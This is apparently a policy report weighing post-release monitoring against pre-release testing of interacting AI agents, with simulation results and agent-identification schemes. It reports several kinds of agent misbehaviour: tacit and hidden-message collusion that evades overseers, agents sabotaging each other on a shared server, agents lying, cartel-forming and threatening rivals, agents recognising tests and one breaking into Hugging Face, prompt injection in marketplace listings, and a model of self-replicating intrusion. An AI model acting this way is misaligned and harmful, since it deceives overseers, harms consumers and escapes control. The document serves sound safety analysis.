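# Monitoring interactions between AI agents after release instead of testing them together beforehand

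## The problem and the proposal

Post-release monitoring of AI agents means collecting and analysing records of what the agents do once people are using them. Companies now release agents that trade and negotiate with agents from other companies and pass work to them, and a group of agents can do harm that none of them would do alone. Developers can look for such harm before release with multi-agent testing, which means running several agents together in a simulated or closed environment. The alternative is to skip or reduce these tests and monitor the released agents instead.

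### What an agent is and how agents meet

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions through tools with little human intervention. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes how agents work as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next plan. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. An agent told to find a cheaper electricity contract might search several sites, hit an error on one, try another route and sign up.

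The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users, but may not have developed it. Microsoft, for example, builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The counterparty is the agent on the other side of an interaction, or that agent's principal.

Agents interact whenever one can change what another does or knows. They can do this through a direct message in plain English, a tool call, in which one agent sends a structured request to a service that another runs, or a document that both can edit. Two selling agents that never exchange messages still affect each other if each reads the other's price before setting its own. Common standards make these interactions easier. For example, the Agent2Agent protocol gives agents from different makers a shared format for messages.

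Reid and colleagues asked firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents across business functions. In many deployments, only one side uses an agent. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate supply contracts for Walmart with human suppliers. Interaction between automated systems is further along in pricing, where large retailers run software that changes prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Consumers' agents have also begun to contact companies' customer service agents, and since January 2026 Mastercard has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. Much of the evidence about groups of agents therefore comes from simulations, or from older and simpler trading and pricing programs.

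### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs each of them £20. Each shop tells its selling agent to earn as much profit as it can. Two shopping agents, working for two households, buy wherever the price is lower. At first the selling agents undercut each other until the kettle costs £22. By then each has seen that whenever it cut its price, the other matched the cut within a minute and both earned less, and that when it raised its price, the other often followed. A few weeks later both charge £30, so each household pays £8 more than it would if the shops were still undercutting each other. The shopping agents still look for the lower price, as their households asked, but the two prices are now the same. No agent has disobeyed an instruction or sent a message to a rival, and an inspector who examined any one of the four would find nothing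 wrong.

Agents can also fail together without a profit motive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports an experiment with simulated cars. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, the convention they used for India. Each model had learned a good rule, but the two rules conflicted. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The researchers chose incompatible rules on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often real agents would clash.

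Conflicting interests make the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues point out that an agent can serve its principal faithfully and still end up in a damaging conflict, because the principals want different things. Making each agent more obedient doesn't prevent such conflicts.

### Collusion, escalation and market distortion

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" broadly to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It is usually secret and at someone else's expense. In explicit collusion, agents agree in messages to act together against the rules or the interests of others. In tacit collusion, as with the kettles, agents reach the same result without messages by reacting to one another's actions. In hidden-message collusion, agents communicate through signals concealed in ordinary-looking text or actions, such as the choice of words in a product description or the timing of a bid.

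A monitor has to look for different evidence depending on whether collusion is explicit or tacit. Explicit collusion leaves incriminating text in the message logs, while tacit collusion may leave no evidence except prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper from a leading machine-learning conference, notes that the major economies punish explicit collusion but largely permit tacit collusion, even though it can do as much harm. Lawmakers could tolerate that gap while tacit collusion was hard for humans to sustain.

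There is real-world evidence that collusion is easier for software. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins rose where stations had only one or two rivals. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, while Hammond and colleagues put it at 28% in markets with two. Both rely on research by Assad and co-authors. Those algorithms were not language models and had no channel for communicating with each other. The evidence on hidden messages comes from the laboratory. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4, now an old model, got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

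Escalation is a series of reactions between agents in which each response is stronger than the last. In a harmless case on Amazon in 2011, two simple pricing programs kept raising their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. In a study by Rivera and co-authors, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, language models controlled eight imaginary nations. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available. In a cascade, an error, an instruction or an action spreads from agent to agent without necessarily growing stronger, and like escalation, this can happen faster than a person can read a log.

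Market distortion means that prices, choices or access in a market have moved away from what competition would produce. Collusion is one of several causes. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and later cancel all but one, which would shut out other diners without any agreement between agents. Thousands of shopping agents reading the same prices could also switch to the same energy supplier on one afternoon, then all switch again when that supplier raises its price to cope. This is the hardest of the three harms to establish, because nobody can observe the price that competition would have produced.

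### Who governs the agents

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least amount of common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. This gives three settings.

In the single-organisation setting, one body governs every agent. For example, a software company might have a lead coding agent that hands parts of a job to worker agents. The company writes all the instructions, can read all the logs and can switch everything off.

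In the shared-platform setting, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, as when rival retailers run pricing agents on an online marketplace. Each retailer can see its own agents but little of its rivals' agents. The marketplace's operator can see the bids and prices that pass through it, but can see the agents' internal records only if the marketplace's terms require retailers to share them.

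The open setting has no common authority. OpenClaw, a free agent program that appeared in January 2026, can check its user in for a flight or deal with a company's customer service anywhere on the web. No register lists the agents it may meet. A deployer may not know whose agent is on the other side, or whether it is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise treating every such counterparty as a possible adversary.

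Giving up testing means something different in each of these settings. A company that governs all its agents can assemble the whole group in a closed environment, so skipping that step is a decision about cost and time. On a shared platform, a realistic group test and a complete monitoring record both require competitors to cooperate. In the open setting, nobody can gather the future counterparties for a test or see all their traffic afterwards, so a monitor's coverage, meaning the share of agents or interactions it can observe, is bound to be partial. The difficulty of testing does not automatically strengthen the case for monitoring, since much of what makes an open group hard to test also makes it hard to monitor.

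### The proposal and who holds it

The strong form of the proposal replaces multi-agent testing with monitoring. Developers would still check each agent alone, but they would monitor how groups behave using agent identifiers (marks showing that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one and whose), activity logs of inputs, outputs and actions, and ecosystem-level telemetry, which pools measurements from many agents and organisations. In the weak form, developers would rely mainly on monitoring but still do some group testing.

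Searches of research preprints, which did not cover the press, blogs or company statements, found no outright advocate of the strong form. The closest is *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes moving safety guarantees out of training and into rules that apply while agents run. The proposed system has a public list of forbidden actions, a monitor that reads action logs and communications, and a controller that fines, restricts or suspends offenders. In the game theory behind this design, an agent's payoff from a set of actions *a* is *u*(*a*), and the institution subtracts a sanction *S*(*a*), leaving *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*). If the sanction for breaking a rule exceeds the most that any agent could gain by breaking it, no agent profits from breaking it on its own, whatever its inner workings.

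That argument assumes the monitor catches every breach. If it catches one in ten, a sanction will deter an agent that weighs the odds only if it is more than ten times the gain. The kettle sellers make £8 of extra profit on each sale, so the fine needed to deter them rises from just over £8 to just over £80 per kettle. Pierucci and colleagues say their institution must be able to detect breaches, judge the evidence and enforce the penalty. They contrast this approach with relying on training, and they do not propose dropping group tests.

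Sympathy for the weak form is easier to find. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, treats oversight as an ongoing process rather than a certificate issued before release, and places its most critical part after deployment. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that information from before release cannot fully predict an AI system's effects and that governments should lead the monitoring. They write about AI in general, not groups of agents. One of their models is the US Food and Drug Administration's tracking of medicines in use. This precedent suits the weak form better than the strong one, because new medicines go through trials before they are sold.

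*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. It concentrates on agents in use because testing before release does not account for what users and deployers do next. They may train the model further, connect it to new tools, or wrap it in software that makes it better at pursuing goals. Two agents built on the same model can end up with different tools and instructions. This is a reason to want monitoring whatever the test results, but the paper does not call for monitoring to replace testing. It also does not urge anyone to adopt its own measures immediately, and asks first for more study of the harm they could do.

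Most specialists on groups of agents want both testing before release and monitoring afterward. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a 2026 memo from a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, recommends evaluating how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict and collusion, and monitoring them continuously with automatic containment. The Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) starts with simplified simulations, followed by closed tests under realistic constraints, a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full release with monitoring. Each stage checks the assumptions of the one before. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, also finds that monitoring is necessary but can't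 replace other evidence.

Google DeepMind's position is harder to place. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes four layers of defence for markets of agents: market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would have to meet safety standards before entering a market, but those standards mostly concern the single agent, such as whether it resists attack and whether an overseer can stop it. The market's rules and monitoring would largely govern the group's behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues want to try out market designs on narrow cases first, but their position on group behaviour is closer to the weak form than the four layers suggest.

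*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* is the furthest from proposing that monitoring replace testing before release. It would bar reasoning agents from market decisions until they had passed a behavioural test. It also gives the clearest statement of the view it opposes, attributed to no one in particular, that gradual release with monitoring, transparency duties and later enforcement may be enough. The paper replies that enforcement needs a violation someone can observe. In its experiments, agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market and drifted into tacit collusion even when their instructions forbade it. The researchers could also steer the agents towards collusion without leaving signs that another language model could find in their reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it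 acts. This is a serious objection to relying on monitoring to catch tacit collusion, but a weaker one for explicit collusion, which leaves messages, or for a price spiral that anyone can see. Certification is also a test in a simulated setting, so its value depends on how well a simulated group predicts a real one.

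## What testing before release can and cannot show

Developers currently publish few multi-agent tests, though they may run more in private. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, mentions only two examples in system cards, the safety reports that AI companies release with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The other example is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Research simulations are the best guide to what group testing could show.

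### How to build a multi-agent test

To test the two kettle sellers together, a tester has to choose the agents, which could be two copies of one product or two rival products with different tools and instructions. The environment could be a mock website with simulated shoppers, and the tester must decide whether the sellers can message each other. The incentive could be an instruction to earn as much profit as possible. The number of rounds matters because ten price changes might show only the early price war, while the climb to £30 might take hundreds. The tester also needs to define failure before the run, for example as an average price above £25 over the last fifty rounds, because a threshold chosen after seeing the results can make almost any run look safe.

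Testers can also introduce faults on purpose. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes tests that delay or corrupt messages to see whether the other agents notice and recover. It also describes planting false or harmful content in one agent and measuring how far it spreads through networks of different shapes.

Each design choice in a pre-release test limits what the test can find. *Market-Bench* (2026) simulates a trading economy and reports results from a single set-up with 20 agents, 8 types of goods and 6 time steps. Its buyers don't remember earlier purchases, so the simulation can't show whether reputation restrains sellers. Six steps also leave sellers little time to learn each other's habits.

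### Shared resources

The best-known simulation of a shared resource is GovSim, which Piatti and co-authors introduced in 2024. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the rules for GovSim's fishing version, in which agents share a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. The simulation lasts at most twelve rounds. In each round, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, all the catches are removed at the same time, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100. If the stock falls below 5, the fishery collapses.

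If five agents each take 10 units from a lake that holds 100, the remaining 50 double back to 100, and the agents can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes one unit more, the stock after regrowth falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth round.

Few of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger closed models survived more often. Stronger models have since replaced those in the study, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) points to later experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

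A September 2026 version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets five agents write their own rules. They can fine a member who catches too much, move resources between members or expel someone. Self-government raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all five. A developer who had tested only the plentiful case would have had good evidence that the safeguard worked, but would not have seen it fail under scarcity, when the group most needs it.

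A test's result also depends on what it measures. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the five measures GovSim uses: how long the resource lasts, how often it survives to the end, the total catch, inequality between agents, and overuse. A group could last all twelve rounds while one agent took most of the fish, and a tester who looked only at survival would call that a success.

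### A simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which agents act for both buyers and sellers. The larger version has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. A customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches for businesses, questions their agents, receives offers and pays for one.

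Each customer's result is *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is the value of having the request met, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If a dish costs $11 on average, *V* is $22, so a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12. A customer who required live music and pays $10 at a restaurant without it loses $10. The researchers added up these results to get consumer welfare and compared it with the best total the market allowed.

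When the simulation gave each shopping agent the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total consumer welfare. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave fast sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slow ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may wait and compare. The finding still shows what a group test can reveal, since a developer who checked a shopping agent on a fixed list of offers might never notice that it accepts the first one to arrive.

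The same simulation tested resistance to manipulation. Some businesses put false awards in their descriptions, or hidden instructions telling agents to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while several weaker models sent all their payments to the cheating business. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) later reported that in a larger network even strong models such as GPT-5 struggled, because single malicious messages spread from agent to agent. Microsoft names different models in the two cases, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of network size, but it does show that a good result in one simulated group is weak evidence about another.

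### Agents with conflicting instructions

The 2024 war game by Rivera and co-authors, which involved eight imaginary nations, is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) studies a more ordinary kind of conflict. In each four-hour episode, researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. No copy knew about the others at the start. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model.

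All the models soon treated the interference as deliberate and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

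Each instruction was harmless alone, so testing one agent at a time would have missed the sabotage. But the rates are less informative than the behaviour, because the agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out, which a careful deployer might not allow, and nobody had told them that others were working on the same program.

### Whether a simulation measures what it claims

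A simulation can produce precise figures that result from its own design. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found this in their own test, where simulated hotel guests bargained with sellers on a platform with two rules. Sellers could not ask about a guest's budget or urgency, and could not force extras such as a sea view into the basic price. At first the rules seemed to leave buyers and sellers better off as a group. But the agents under the rules also used a different offer form, and the buyers chose by a different procedure. Zhu and Chang then gave everyone the same form and procedure.

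| Size of model (parameters) | Gain from the rules, first version | Gain with the same form and procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Even the remaining gain for the largest model could be due to chance. Zhu and Chang took the four guests who had gained the most, an average of 229 units, and ran their negotiations three more times. The average gain fell to 37.6 units, and the margin of error included zero. In this small sample, about half of the variation came from differences between repeated runs of the same negotiation.

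Another check examined whether the sellers pursued the goal the test assumed. Sellers with a stronger instruction to pursue profit earned 33.8 units on average, compared with 57.5 for sellers with the standard instruction. The check covered only three guests, so it doesn't show that such instructions backfire in general. Still, sellers that appear to cooperate in a simulation may only be bad at pursuing profit, in which case their behavior is little guide to a market whose sellers are good at it.

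When Zhu and Chang replaced the language models with simple programs, the rules' effect on total welfare depended on the type of seller. The rules reduced welfare by 24.5 units when the seller perfectly maximised profit, but raised it by 18.7 when the seller forced guests to buy extras worth less than they cost to provide. Buyers gained 44 units in both cases, so a tester who measured only buyers' gains would have missed the difference. The models in this study were small and old, but the errors it exposes do not depend on model size.

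Human markets are only a limited guide to how AI agents will behave. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets with a 2011 experiment on people, in which sellers knew more than buyers about the service the buyer needed. Among competing human sellers, efficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.34 when sellers could no longer charge for a service they had not provided. With the same change, efficiency fell from 0.47 to 0.09 in one set of simulated markets. Real agents may behave like the simulated ones, like people, or like neither. Finding out requires records of real agents, so the tests can't be validated without monitoring.

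### Unknown counterparties and rare failures

Suppose twenty companies each sell one agent product, and five agents meet at a time. A product can appear more than once, because several households may use it. The number of possible line-ups is the number of ways to choose 5 items from 20 with repeats allowed:

C(20 + 5 − 1, 5) = C(24, 5) = 42,504

Running each line-up 300 times would take about 12.8 million simulations. Each time a company updated its product, the 8,855 line-ups that include it would need retesting. In the open setting, the tester wouldn't have the list of twenty products, and the products' owners would have no duty to supply copies.

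The figure exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because many products run on the same few models, and agents built on one model often act alike. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents starting the same programming job chose the same name for their branch of the code. If the twenty products used only five models, and only the model mattered, there would be 126 line-ups. Tools and instructions matter too, so the useful number is somewhere between the two. But when one agent makes a mistake, many similar agents are likely to make it at the same time.

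The number of runs also limits what testing can show. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a market with a million such interactions a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

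Research simulations rarely include enough runs to rule out rare failures. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) says that market studies typically report few independent runs because running the models is expensive. Bansal and colleagues used five. That is enough to detect a habit that appears in most purchases, since each run contains many customers. But if the whole market collapsed in none of the five runs, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Test results also apply only to the conditions tested, so thirty thousand clean runs with one line-up of agents would put no limit on the failure rate in the other 42,503 line-ups.

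### Changing environments and agents that recognise a test

Once agents enter a market, people and companies adjust to them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier rounds. In a real market, restaurants would soon learn that shopping agents take the first offer. They would invest in faster replies, perhaps while serving worse food or charging more, and a restaurant that had done well in the simulation might go out of business. A tester can add learning to a simulation but has to guess how quickly people and companies will respond.

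The agents change as well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that a test result stays valid until somebody changes the system, but an agent that keeps a memory can behave differently a week later without any update. Another is that a tester can learn about the whole by examining its parts. The paper is about military command, but both problems arise elsewhere too. It recommends giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for what remains uncertain.

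Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Needham and co-authors reported in 2025 that language models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Simulated economies offer plenty of clues, since a town with 300 Mexican restaurants and no other businesses is unrealistic, and famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma probably appear many times in the models' training text. An agent might behave well because it expects to be graded, or ruthlessly because it takes the market for a game with no victims. Agents can also try to beat the test itself, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

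Making a simulation more realistic reduces the chance that a model will recognize it as a test, but doesn't remove it, because testers can't be sure which clues the model uses. Records of real use avoid the artificial setting, which is one of the better arguments for monitoring.

### Effects that depend on the size of the population

Some failures appear only when there are enough agents. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the teams grew. In another experiment, agents competing for places in a job queue began checking it up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

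A more alarming possibility is still only theory. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, published a mathematical model in October 2026 of agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. Let *N* be the number of agents working together. In each period they make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). Success adds an average of κ new agents for each existing one. A fraction μ of the agents disappears in the same period, for instance because defenders shut them down. If τ is the average length of an attempt, the population changes at the rate

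τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

so it grows only if *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. If agents work separately, the chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are. Either any population grows or none does. If they share the work, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure shrinks as the group gets larger:

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−β)

Here *N*₀ is the size of the group in the test, *p*₀ is its success rate, and β measures how much the agents gain from working together. The population at which growth begins is then

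*N*\* = *N*₀[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In a worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The group needs a 20% success rate to grow, so it shrinks and looks safe. With β at 0.035, a group reaches that rate at about 463 agents. A population of 500 would therefore grow, even though no individual agent is more capable.

The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to OpenAI's published results on a software-exploitation benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, each from only three data points. In the same example, those values give thresholds of roughly 1,780 and 88. The benchmark didn't test whether agents could set up more agents, so neither threshold is a forecast. The model also assumes that the supply of computers to break into never runs out and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones. In one variant, where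 communication bottlenecks limit the benefit of teamwork, there may be no threshold.

Crawley and Tanaka's warning about test size is more persuasive than any of the numbers. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. They propose increasing the population gradually in a controlled environment, measuring success at each size, and repeating this for every new generation of models.

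The same equations also suggest how monitoring could help. If defenders removed agents a quarter faster, the required success rate in the worked example would rise from 20% to 25%, and the threshold would rise from 463 to about 2,900. Small improvements in detection could therefore make a large difference, provided that someone acts on what is detected before the population passes the threshold.

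### What a simulation can establish

These limits matter most when a test finds no failure, since one well-documented failure is enough to show that it can happen. Before the Anthropic experiment, a deployer might have doubted that three coding agents with harmless instructions would attack one another. Now the deployer can withhold administrator rights or tell the agents about each other before such an attack happens on a customer's server.

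Simulations also let researchers change one thing at a time. Bansal and colleagues gave shopping agents three identical businesses and varied only their order in the search results. The strongest models chose among them almost evenly, while one small model picked the third business listed about twice as often as chance would predict. In a real market, the business at the top of the list is often cheaper or better known, so monitoring could show that it sells more, but the reason would be hard to determine. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) calls simulation necessary because markets of many different interacting agents quickly become too complicated to solve with equations.

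Most importantly, testing before release lets developers fix problems before anyone is harmed. Claude models in Vending-Bench Arena lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. With monitoring alone, real customers would have been refused refunds. But agents may not stay inside a simulation, as the Hugging Face break-in shows, and they can then do real harm.

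### Testing properties instead of scenarios

Researchers could reduce the number of group tests by studying the properties of agents that affect how groups turn out, such as whether an agent keeps a promise when doing so is no longer in its interest, gives in to threats, or can tell when a counterparty is lying. They would first use group experiments to find out which properties matter, then measure those properties in each product. In GovSim, an example of the first step, groups sustained a shared resource better when agents considered what would happen if everyone acted as they were about to.

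If researchers assessed each product separately and predicted group behavior from the results, twenty products would need twenty assessments instead of 42,504 group tests. Researchers could measure a property through many short tasks, which are easier to disguise as ordinary work than a toy economy. They could also distinguish agents that are willing to cooperate from agents that simply fail to pursue a goal. They would then use whole simulations to check the predictions.

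A property that helps one group of agents can harm another. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The groups would have done better if their agents had been more willing to believe a lone dissenter. In a separate experiment, however, agents made worse decisions because they believed a source that was lying, so a single score for trust would not predict both results. Property tests can reduce the amount of group testing, but researchers still need group experiments to interpret the scores and notice properties they have left out.

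### Joint tests between companies

Competing companies could also test their agents together in one environment. This suits a shared platform best, because the operator already sets the rules and could require a test before entry. *Magentic Marketplace* shows that this is technically manageable. Each agent runs separately and connects to the market through a standard interface, where it registers, finds out which actions are available and acts. A company could therefore take part without handing its model or instructions to a rival.

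Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the missing capabilities that other safeguards depend on. The obstacles to it are mostly commercial. Someone has to pay for the test environment and decide who sees the results. Retailers may object that a test would reveal how low their agents will price. The test could also create the problem it is meant to detect, if rivals learn from it how each other's agents respond to a price cut. The operator of the test could limit this by keeping the detailed records private and wiping the agents' memories afterwards.

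A company could also submit a more cautious version of its agent than the one it sells, or change the agent a week after the test. The joint test would then have covered a different group of agents from the one in the market. To rely on the results, the platform would need a way to check that the agent in its market is the version that was tested.

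## Identifying the agents

A platform must be able to tell one agent from another to check an agent's version or to monitor its interactions. Suppose ten selling agents each account for 4% of the kettles sold in an online marketplace. If they belong to ten retailers, no retailer has much power over the price. If one retailer owns all ten, it controls 40% of sales, and a shopper who compares the ten prices sees only one company's prices. The sales records could look the same in both cases, so the monitor has to know who owns the agents.

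An identifier also links records from different services. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a malfunctioning agent that spams several discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can move on to another forum, whose operators don't know what it did elsewhere. If the agent presents the same identifier everywhere, its deployer receives several complaints about one agent and can shut it down. Accounts and access tokens can't link the records this way, because each service issues its own. An agent could link them by sending the same name to every service, but anyone could copy that name.

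### Which outputs, which viewers, which agent

According to *Visibility into AI Agents*, the designer of an identifier chooses which outputs carry it, who can see it, and how precisely it points to one agent.

The way to attach an identifier depends on the agent's output. A picture can carry a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the image, while a request to a website can carry an extra line of text called a header. Users who want to hide an agent's involvement can often remove a watermark. Designers can save effort by requiring identifiers only for important actions, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. This works less well for some harms, such as collusion, which agents can carry out through many small messages that would each look unimportant alone.

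In a payment, the bank, the seller and the company behind the payment software might each need to see an agent's identifier. Other agents may need it too, so they can recognise and avoid agents with a bad record. Auditors and regulators might get it later, from stored records. The deployer doesn't have to show everyone the same information. A seller might learn only that the buyer has passed an identity check, while a regulator could learn the buyer's name.

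The least specific identifier shows only that an AI agent took part, which is enough for a law that requires bots to disclose that they aren't human. The most specific identifies an instance, which *IDs for AI Systems* treats as roughly one user's continuous session with a system. The paper proposes an identifier that combines a system code with an instance code. The deployer would create a new instance code for each new session, keep the old code when a user reopens a saved session, and change the system code when someone retrains the model. If one instance started others, their identifiers would link back to it.

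A user could break these links by pasting an old conversation into a new session. The deployer could search for such copies by comparing the text of each user's sessions, but according to the paper, this is intrusive and suitable only where the stakes are high.

The detail needed to identify an agent depends on the harm being investigated. A monitor needs to know each agent's principal to discover that ten sellers have one owner. Knowing which model the agents run on helps explain why thousands of shopping agents switched energy supplier on the same afternoon. Tracing a false instruction from agent to agent requires identifying each instance. An identifier designed for one of these jobs may be useless for the others.

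### Agent cards

Most of an identifier's value comes from the information it links to. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes collecting that information in an agent card. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) define a much simpler card that operators could publish today in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*. Their October 2026 draft is a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

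| Subject | Card proposed in 2024 | Card in the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Test results, past incidents, other models and software it depends on | No field |
| Individual agent | Goal, tools, permissions, lifetime, who or what created it | Name, purpose, content sought, expected number of requests, whether a user triggers them |
| People and companies | User, developers, provider of computing power, people it has dealt with | Contact details, link to a page about the agent |

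The example in the draft describes a bot that searches for pictures of cats when a user asks, and makes ten requests a second on average. This information would help a website plan for the traffic, but it wouldn't help a monitor identify the bot's principal, its model or the agent that created it. The draft provides a process for adding fields, so later versions could cover these.

Every bot-specific entry on the card is also the operator's own claim, and Guerreiro and colleagues forbid software that reads the card from treating those claims as verified behaviour. Even a card that was accurate when written can go out of date. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the safety document it published with the original.

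### How a signed identifier works

Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing the requests that agents and other automated programs send to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an IETF draft from September, describes the scheme. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, and Major works for Google. An operator signs requests with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check a signature with the linked public key, but can't use that key to create one.

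Suppose a company wants an online kettle shop to recognise its shopping agent.

1. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website. No outside authority has to approve this.
2. When the agent requests a page from the shop, it adds three headers. They contain the signature, a description of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key.
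3. The shop fetches the key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the shop could not obtain the key, "unverified".
4. To replace a key, the company publishes the new one beside the old one and later deletes the old one. The address stays the same, so the shop still recognises the agent.

An agent's identifier is an address, and it is only an unverified claim until the shop dealing with the agent finds a matching key there.

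The scheme has no way to revoke a key immediately. If a thief steals the private key, the company can delete the matching public key from its website, but shops will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their saved copies. If a shop stores each copy for 24 hours and refreshed it a minute before the deletion, the thief can use the key there for almost another day.

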